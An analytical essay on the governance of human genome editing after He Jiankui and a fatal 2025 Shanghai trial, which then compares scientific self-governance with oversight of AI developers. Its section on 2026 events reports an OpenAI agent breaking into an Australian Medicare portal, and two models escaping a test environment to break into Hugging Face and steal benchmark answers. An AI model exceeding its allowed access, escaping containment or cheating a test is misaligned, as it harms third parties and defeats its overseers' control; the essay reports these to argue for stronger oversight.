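A trial in Shanghai shows how much can still go unreported. The edits to a child's brain cells were somatic, not heritable, so the new law on embryos did not apply. But the trial took place two years after the ethics-review measures, which makes it a fair test of disclosure.

On 24 March 2025 doctors at Xinhua Hospital injected a six-year-old girl with viruses carrying a base editor, a refined form of CRISPR that changes a single DNA letter. They hoped to correct a mutation that was slowing her development. Her condition was not life-threatening, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). She died seven days later of a severe immune reaction. The public learned of this in July 2026 from an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch, introduced in *A couple paid more than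 $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026). By then Zilong Qiu, the neuroscientist who led the work, had published the animal experiments in *Nature* without mentioning her.

Unlike He Jiankui, Qiu's team had a genuine ethics approval, but it was a weak safeguard. A city inquiry, whose full findings appear in CCTV News' *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026), found that the hospital's ethics committee had asked for more safety data and then approved the trial without receiving them. Qiu's team did not promptly tell the doctor in charge about warning signs from monkey experiments. The consent form mentioned serious complications but did not highlight the risk of death. The parents had paid for much of the research, and four researchers had also accepted money and gifts from them.

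Publicity led to much harsher penalties over the death. The ethics committee met two days after the patient died, blamed the treatment and called for an end to the study. The hospital was fined about $3,600 and the responsible physician received verbal counselling, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). *Nature* attached a warning to the paper and the university opened an investigation only after the press reports, as Retraction Watch (2026) describes. In November 2026 the authorities dismissed Qiu and a colleague and barred them from government science projects for five years. Several others lost their posts or were demoted or warned, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026).

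*The M Case* (Impact Ethics, 2026) likens Qiu to "a second He Jiankui". The comparison places too little blame on the hospital committee that approved this trial and on the local officials who penalised the hospital without telling the public what had happened.

Two more deaths in Chinese trials came to light that summer. *Three deaths in China shake trust* (Cross, 2026) reports that all three occurred in investigator-initiated trials, which hospitals can approve without the national drug regulator. One of the deaths went undisclosed for about 15 months, according to *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026). Several researchers told Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm to patients. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 restrict such trials to top-tier hospitals and toughen the penalties. The girl in Shanghai died before then,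 so her case is not evidence that the regulations failed, though it does weaken the idea that He Jiankui's imprisonment had taught Chinese gene editors to be open.

### The WHO committee

None of these Chinese rules gave scientists abroad a place to report their doubts. The World Health Organization (WHO) took up that problem in December 2018, when it set up an 18-member advisory committee to propose global standards for governing both somatic and heritable human genome editing.

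In March 2019 the committee took an interim position that it would be irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed with clinical uses of heritable editing. That July the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked regulators in all countries not to allow further work of this kind until its implications had been properly considered. The summit statements had taken much the same position, but the WHO speaks directly to health ministries, although it cannot compel them to act.

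In its final reports, published in July 2021, the committee recommended two measures to address weaknesses that the circle of trust had exposed. One was an international registry of clinical trials that use genome editing. The other was a channel for people to confidentially report research they suspected of being illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe.

WHO built the registry on its established platform for clinical trials, which collects entries from national registries. This makes it cheap to run, but it can list only what researchers choose to register. The Shanghai team had an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, but Borrell found that nobody had updated it for more than a year.

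There is much less evidence that the reporting channel has worked. No public record suggests that it has handled a case, and the parents in Shanghai took their documents to journalists. A scientist who learned of a planned pregnancy today might know that the WHO disapproved, but would still struggle to find out where to report it.

### What has held others back

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, is the closest thing to a direct test of deterrence. In June 2019, seven months after the outcry over the twins, he said he was considering implanting edited embryos. He first proposed to edit CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had targeted, and later turned to a gene that causes inherited deafness. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* (Xue and Shang, 2022) lists him among the researchers who openly said heritable editing was their ultimate aim even after the call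 for a moratorium. He thought parents, not scientists, should make the decision.

Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, in line with the WHO's position, and Zou and colleagues report that Rebrikov has not gone ahead because he lacks official approval. The condemnation of He Jiankui evidently hadn't changed his mind. The need for a permit stopped him because he was willing to ask for one. This is an encouraging sign about regulators, and perhaps about the WHO, but someone who planned to forge the approval would not have asked for it.

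He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and went back to gene editing. By early 2023 he was promoting a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The therapy would involve somatic editing. Zhang and Lei write that the restrictions on his research were still not public, so other scientists could not tell what he was allowed to do. Chinese academics also avoided criticising him openly because they considered the subject politically sensitive.

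In February 2023 Zhang and Lei invited him to a public meeting with about 110 participants, where he refused to answer questions from the audience. Chinese media then challenged his new project for the first time, and he stopped marketing it to patients online. This is better evidence for self-governance than the 122 signatures, because scientists and bioethicists with no legal powers helped to change what he was doing. It worked because they challenged him in public, which the circle of trust had not done. Later that year he proposed using embryos to study a genetic variant thought to protect against Alzheimer's disease, and said none of the embryos would be used for a pregnancy.

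In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were also openly working towards embryo editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Congress still barred the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing a trial, so to run one they would have to wait for the law to change or go abroad.

So the taboo looks weaker than it did in 2018. The main professional society for stem-cell research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted" in 2021, and Zou and colleagues note that South Africa's 2024 guidelines are more encouraging of it than other countries' rules. Law is a more plausible restraint. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. A company that needs investors, clinics and insurance can't easily ignore those policies.

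The technique's risks also deter people. Xue and Shang list off-target edits, mosaicism and damaged chromosomes among the unsolved problems. Doctors can accept some of these risks in a sick patient with no alternative, and in early 2025 a team in Philadelphia used a custom base editor to treat an infant with a life-threatening metabolic disorder. The risks are harder to accept in an embryo, because an early mistake can affect every organ and be passed on to the next generation.

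Most couples also have no medical need for heritable editing. Those at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually create several embryos by IVF, test them and transfer one without the mutation, which Xue and Shang describe as safer and cheaper than editing. Embryo selection fails mainly in rare cases where every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have the same recessive condition. Low medical demand probably explains the restraint of ordinary fertility clinics better than anything that happened to He Jiankui. But it would not deter companies that wanted to sell enhancement, and Xue and Shang suspect that the greatest pressure for heritable editing may have nothing to do with disease.

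There are too few cases to separate these causes. Researchers had been able to edit genes with CRISPR for about six years when the twins were born, and in that time one team is known to have started pregnancies with edited embryos. No other team is known to have done so in the eight years since. A fall from one to none is weak evidence of a trend, and risk and low demand could have caused it without any prison sentence. Even Baltimore and Lovell-Badge are reluctant to credit the summit statements. The threat of seven years in prison probably deters scientists who work in China, but that is deterrence by the state rather than scientific self-governance.

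The count of confirmed births may also be incomplete. The death in Shanghai took 16 months to become public, even though there were hospital records, a fine and two angry parents. A healthy child born from an edited embryo would produce far less evidence, and the parents would have good reason to keep quiet.

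## What the case can and cannot teach about governing AI

Several writers have looked to genetics for guidance on AI, but few say much about He Jiankui. Most argue from Asilomar, which mainly shows what makes researchers comply with limits. The Shenzhen experiment shows what happens when a researcher breaks one and the people who know tell nobody who could stop him.

### Comparisons with genome editing

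Baltimore and Lovell-Badge wrote their account of the summit statements for a book on AI in science and offer the statements as an example to follow. They think scientific leaders should propose guiding principles for developing AI and using it in research. They add that "more stringent governance may be necessary" and admit that the summit organisers could not monitor laboratories around the world.

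The chapter does credit the 2015 statement with one benefit: it gave the Hong Kong organisers a "guidepost" when the news broke. A few committee members questioned He Jiankui, compared his answers with the 2015 conditions and concluded that he had acted irresponsibly. An agreed standard makes it easier to condemn a breach quickly, but by then the twins had been born. The chapter discusses AI as a research tool, so it offers little guidance on companies that build and sell the most capable systems.

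The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, treats germline modification as an encouraging precedent. It asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. To show that a pause was possible, it says society "has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects". A footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as examples. It does not mention He Jiankui, although the twins had been born four years earlier.

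"Pause Giant AI Experiments", a 2023 open letter, cited the halt on heritable gene editing as a precedent, which is only partly right. The halt has largely held, but many countries have policies against heritable editing, the technique is risky and few couples need it. The AI labs faced no comparable laws and had plenty of customers, and none of the leading ones paused. The letter did call for two things that the 2015 gene-editing summit had not: a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs did not agree to pause quickly.

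In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". These conditions closely resemble those of the 2015 summit, and they raise the same problem of who would decide that they had been met.

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which grew out of Jasanoff and Hurlbut's proposal, held its own summit in 2025 and called for a charter on emerging technologies. The call extends their argument that scientists should not decide alone which questions society gets to discuss. A charter could give more people a say in the rules, but somebody would still have to find and stop those who broke them.

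### Comparisons with Asilomar

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, is the most careful comparison. Grace found that informal pressure had worked surprisingly well, even after the 1974 pause ended. Companies were not bound by the NIH guidelines but followed them more rigorously than most academic laboratories, because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. Fear of the law also helped. On the last night of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone, which frightened participants into agreeing on recommendations the next day.

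However, the dangers that worried the participants turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody knows whether their rules would have contained a real one. Grace also writes that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose objection had led Paul Berg to shelve an experiment, said he would probably have explained away his own worries if his work had been at stake. This bias is a good reason to distrust any system in which AI developers assess their own models.

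Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for similar efforts elsewhere and found only six that seemed relevant to AI. They were more likely to occur when

- the risk was salient;
- the government looked ready to step in;
- the field was small;
- gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported the effort;
- well-known scientists did too.

Loke spent only an hour or two on each candidate case and warns that the findings may not generalise. Still, most of the conditions fit AI in 2026, if the field means the few leading companies. Journals have less influence over these companies, which can sell a model without publishing a paper. But the conditions help explain why people start to govern themselves, not whether they succeed. Genome editing had famous scientists and a salient risk in 2015, and the summit produced a rule. Loke also notes that governments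 usually make such rules firmer later, as the NIH did after Asilomar.

The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser are more sceptical. In *We've Been Here Before*, they examine nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the lie detector, and conclude that self-policing by experts is "never enough" to earn lasting public trust. Their best example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, after Asilomar. In June 1976, on the evening when federal officials announced the NIH guidelines, the city's mayor opened a public hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. A review board of residents, doctors and officials then met in public twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977, the city council passed an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines, creating a local biohazards committee and requiring regular laboratory inspections.

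Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict local oversight evidently didn't drive the research away. This doesn't prove that the scientists' rules would have failed without that oversight, but the residents did add inspection, which Asilomar lacked. Inspection might have exposed He Jiankui, since nobody in the circle of trust appears to have checked his ethics approval with the hospital.

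Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, apply the usual criticisms of Asilomar to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short commitments drawn up at the same conference centre that January. For example, developers should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", and systems that improve or copy themselves should be under "strict safety and control measures". The principles do not specify those measures or name anyone to check them. They also contain no commitment for signatories to report colleagues who ignore them, and neither did the 2015 summit statement.

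Blue and Hogan object that the AI meeting was invitation-only, that prominent critics of the industry were absent, and that many of those involved had money at stake. The 1975 organisers were mostly publicly funded scientists. Berg later warned that scientists from public institutions must act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Grace's evidence about companies suggests he was too pessimistic, but the biotechnology firms of the 1970s had much less to lose by complying than AI companies do now.

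Their other main complaint is that talk of superintelligence distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and discrimination. This complaint has aged less well. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They were especially worried about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, a danger the 2017 principles had already covered. The complaint about who was in the room does apply to the AI principles, but they can't fairly be accused of considering only immediate risks, as the Asilomar geneticists can.

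### A breach in Australia

Two events in 2026 show how self-governance by AI companies works in practice. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed non-public as well as public files. The agent reached four government systems in all.

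Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for about two months. OpenAI found it in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing activity because of another incident. In July the company had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing.

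Once OpenAI knew about the Australian breach, it alone decided when to tell the victim. It waited nearly four weeks, then sent a five-paragraph email on 10 September to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Officials there read it the next day but didn't alert the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security, until 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details a week later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

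Australia could investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law, but it could not demand a report on a breach it didn't know about. The scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans also had information that the authorities lacked. OpenAI had less excuse for its delay than they did, because Australia has a national agency for cyber attacks, while Porteus had no obvious office to call. But OpenAI did eventually report its breach to the people affected, whereas none of the scientists in the circle of trust is known to have reported He Jiankui's plans to any authority.

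### The cryptography findings

In the other event, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. They have restricted access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

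At first only the companies knew. By their own account, they told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public found out on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements after several days of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. So a small group of company staff and American officials made decisions about mathematics that people in every country rely on.

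It is less clear who could have overruled the companies. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times story, the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their joint statement announced no pause. The NSA had apparently made only a request, and nobody has publicly tested whether the government could have made it an order.

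The companies handled this far better than the circle of trust handled the embryo trial, because they told an authority that could act, and did so before anyone is known to have been hurt. But the flaws were also easier to report, since they were in other people's mathematics and finding them showed off the companies' models. The Medicare email was a late admission of failure, so the Australian case is the better guide to how a company behaves when the breach is its own.

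Restricting the findings has risks too. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing on nuclear fission. When Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, they took this as confirmation that fission mattered and pressed their government harder. The two companies have told rivals even more plainly that there is something to find, though they probably had little choice, because people don't replace working cryptography without being given a reason.

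### How AI compares on the four tasks

AI developers have written plenty of rules, but few are as definite as the 2015 limit. It is easy to tell whether a doctor has transferred an edited embryo to a womb, but much harder to tell when a model has become too dangerous. OpenAI's safety policy, for instance, pledges to pause development if a model reaches the top risk level, "critical", until the company has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did, although it deactivated the unreleased model involved. OpenAI itself judges whether it must pause, much as He Jiankui judged his own compliance when he assured Alta Charo that he had met all ten of the 2017 criteria.

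Detection is somewhat more promising in AI than in gene editing. A break-in leaves traces on someone else's computers, and Hugging Face found them without OpenAI's help, whereas a gene-edited baby looks like any other. But the Australian government missed the traces on its own server. Outsiders would find it even harder to detect a dangerous result that never left the company, and only the staff could report it. The statement by 1,200 employees suggests that many are willing to speak, though they spoke alongside senior executives, including Anthropic's chief executive. Reporting your own employer alone takes more courage, and the circle of trust shows how many people can know something without anyone raising the alarm.

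The US government has already shown that it can make AI companies suspend or delay models, whereas no regulator is known to have intervened in He Jiankui's trial before the story broke. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan notes that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. Controls on release would also have come too late to prevent the break-ins in Australia and at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was training or testing its models.

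Punishment is the least developed part of AI governance. Condemnation and prison can deter a scientist but not a software agent, so any penalty has to fall on the developer. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing the problems in the Australian case. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

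### Which differences matter most

In some ways, AI should be easier to oversee than He Jiankui's work was. He needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and a tool that thousands of laboratories already had. Training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power, which the 2023 letter proposed that governments track. Only a few organisations can afford that much, so inspectors would have far fewer places to visit. Governments are also watching AI companies more closely than anyone watched He, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. Oversight is harder abroad, however, because an American inspector can't walk into a Chinese laboratory, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that American labs are not the only ones.

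Other differences make the warning stronger. He Jiankui was an outlier. Leaders in his field publicly opposed what he did, and his peers could shun him without losing much themselves. In AI, the leading firms are pushing hardest, so there is no larger and more cautious establishment to shame them. Demand is also much greater. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease have a safer alternative to embryo editing, while an AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are fiercer.

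The law also supported the summits' limits, though only weakly in China. Fewer laws reinforce the voluntary limits of AI companies. If self-governance failed to stop one man under those easier conditions, it is unlikely to restrain several rich companies on its own.

The scale of possible harm matters most. He Jiankui's experiment put three children, and perhaps their descendants, at risk, and the authorities could still punish him and tighten the rules afterwards. Grace illustrates why that approach can fail with the example of a dangerous organism that escapes from a laboratory about once a month. Better safety procedures halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the problem, but if it can destroy civilisation, they only delay the catastrophe by about a month. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that could do irreversible damage.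 One known breach in eight years would be a respectable record for many kinds of research, but not for research in which a single breach could be catastrophic.
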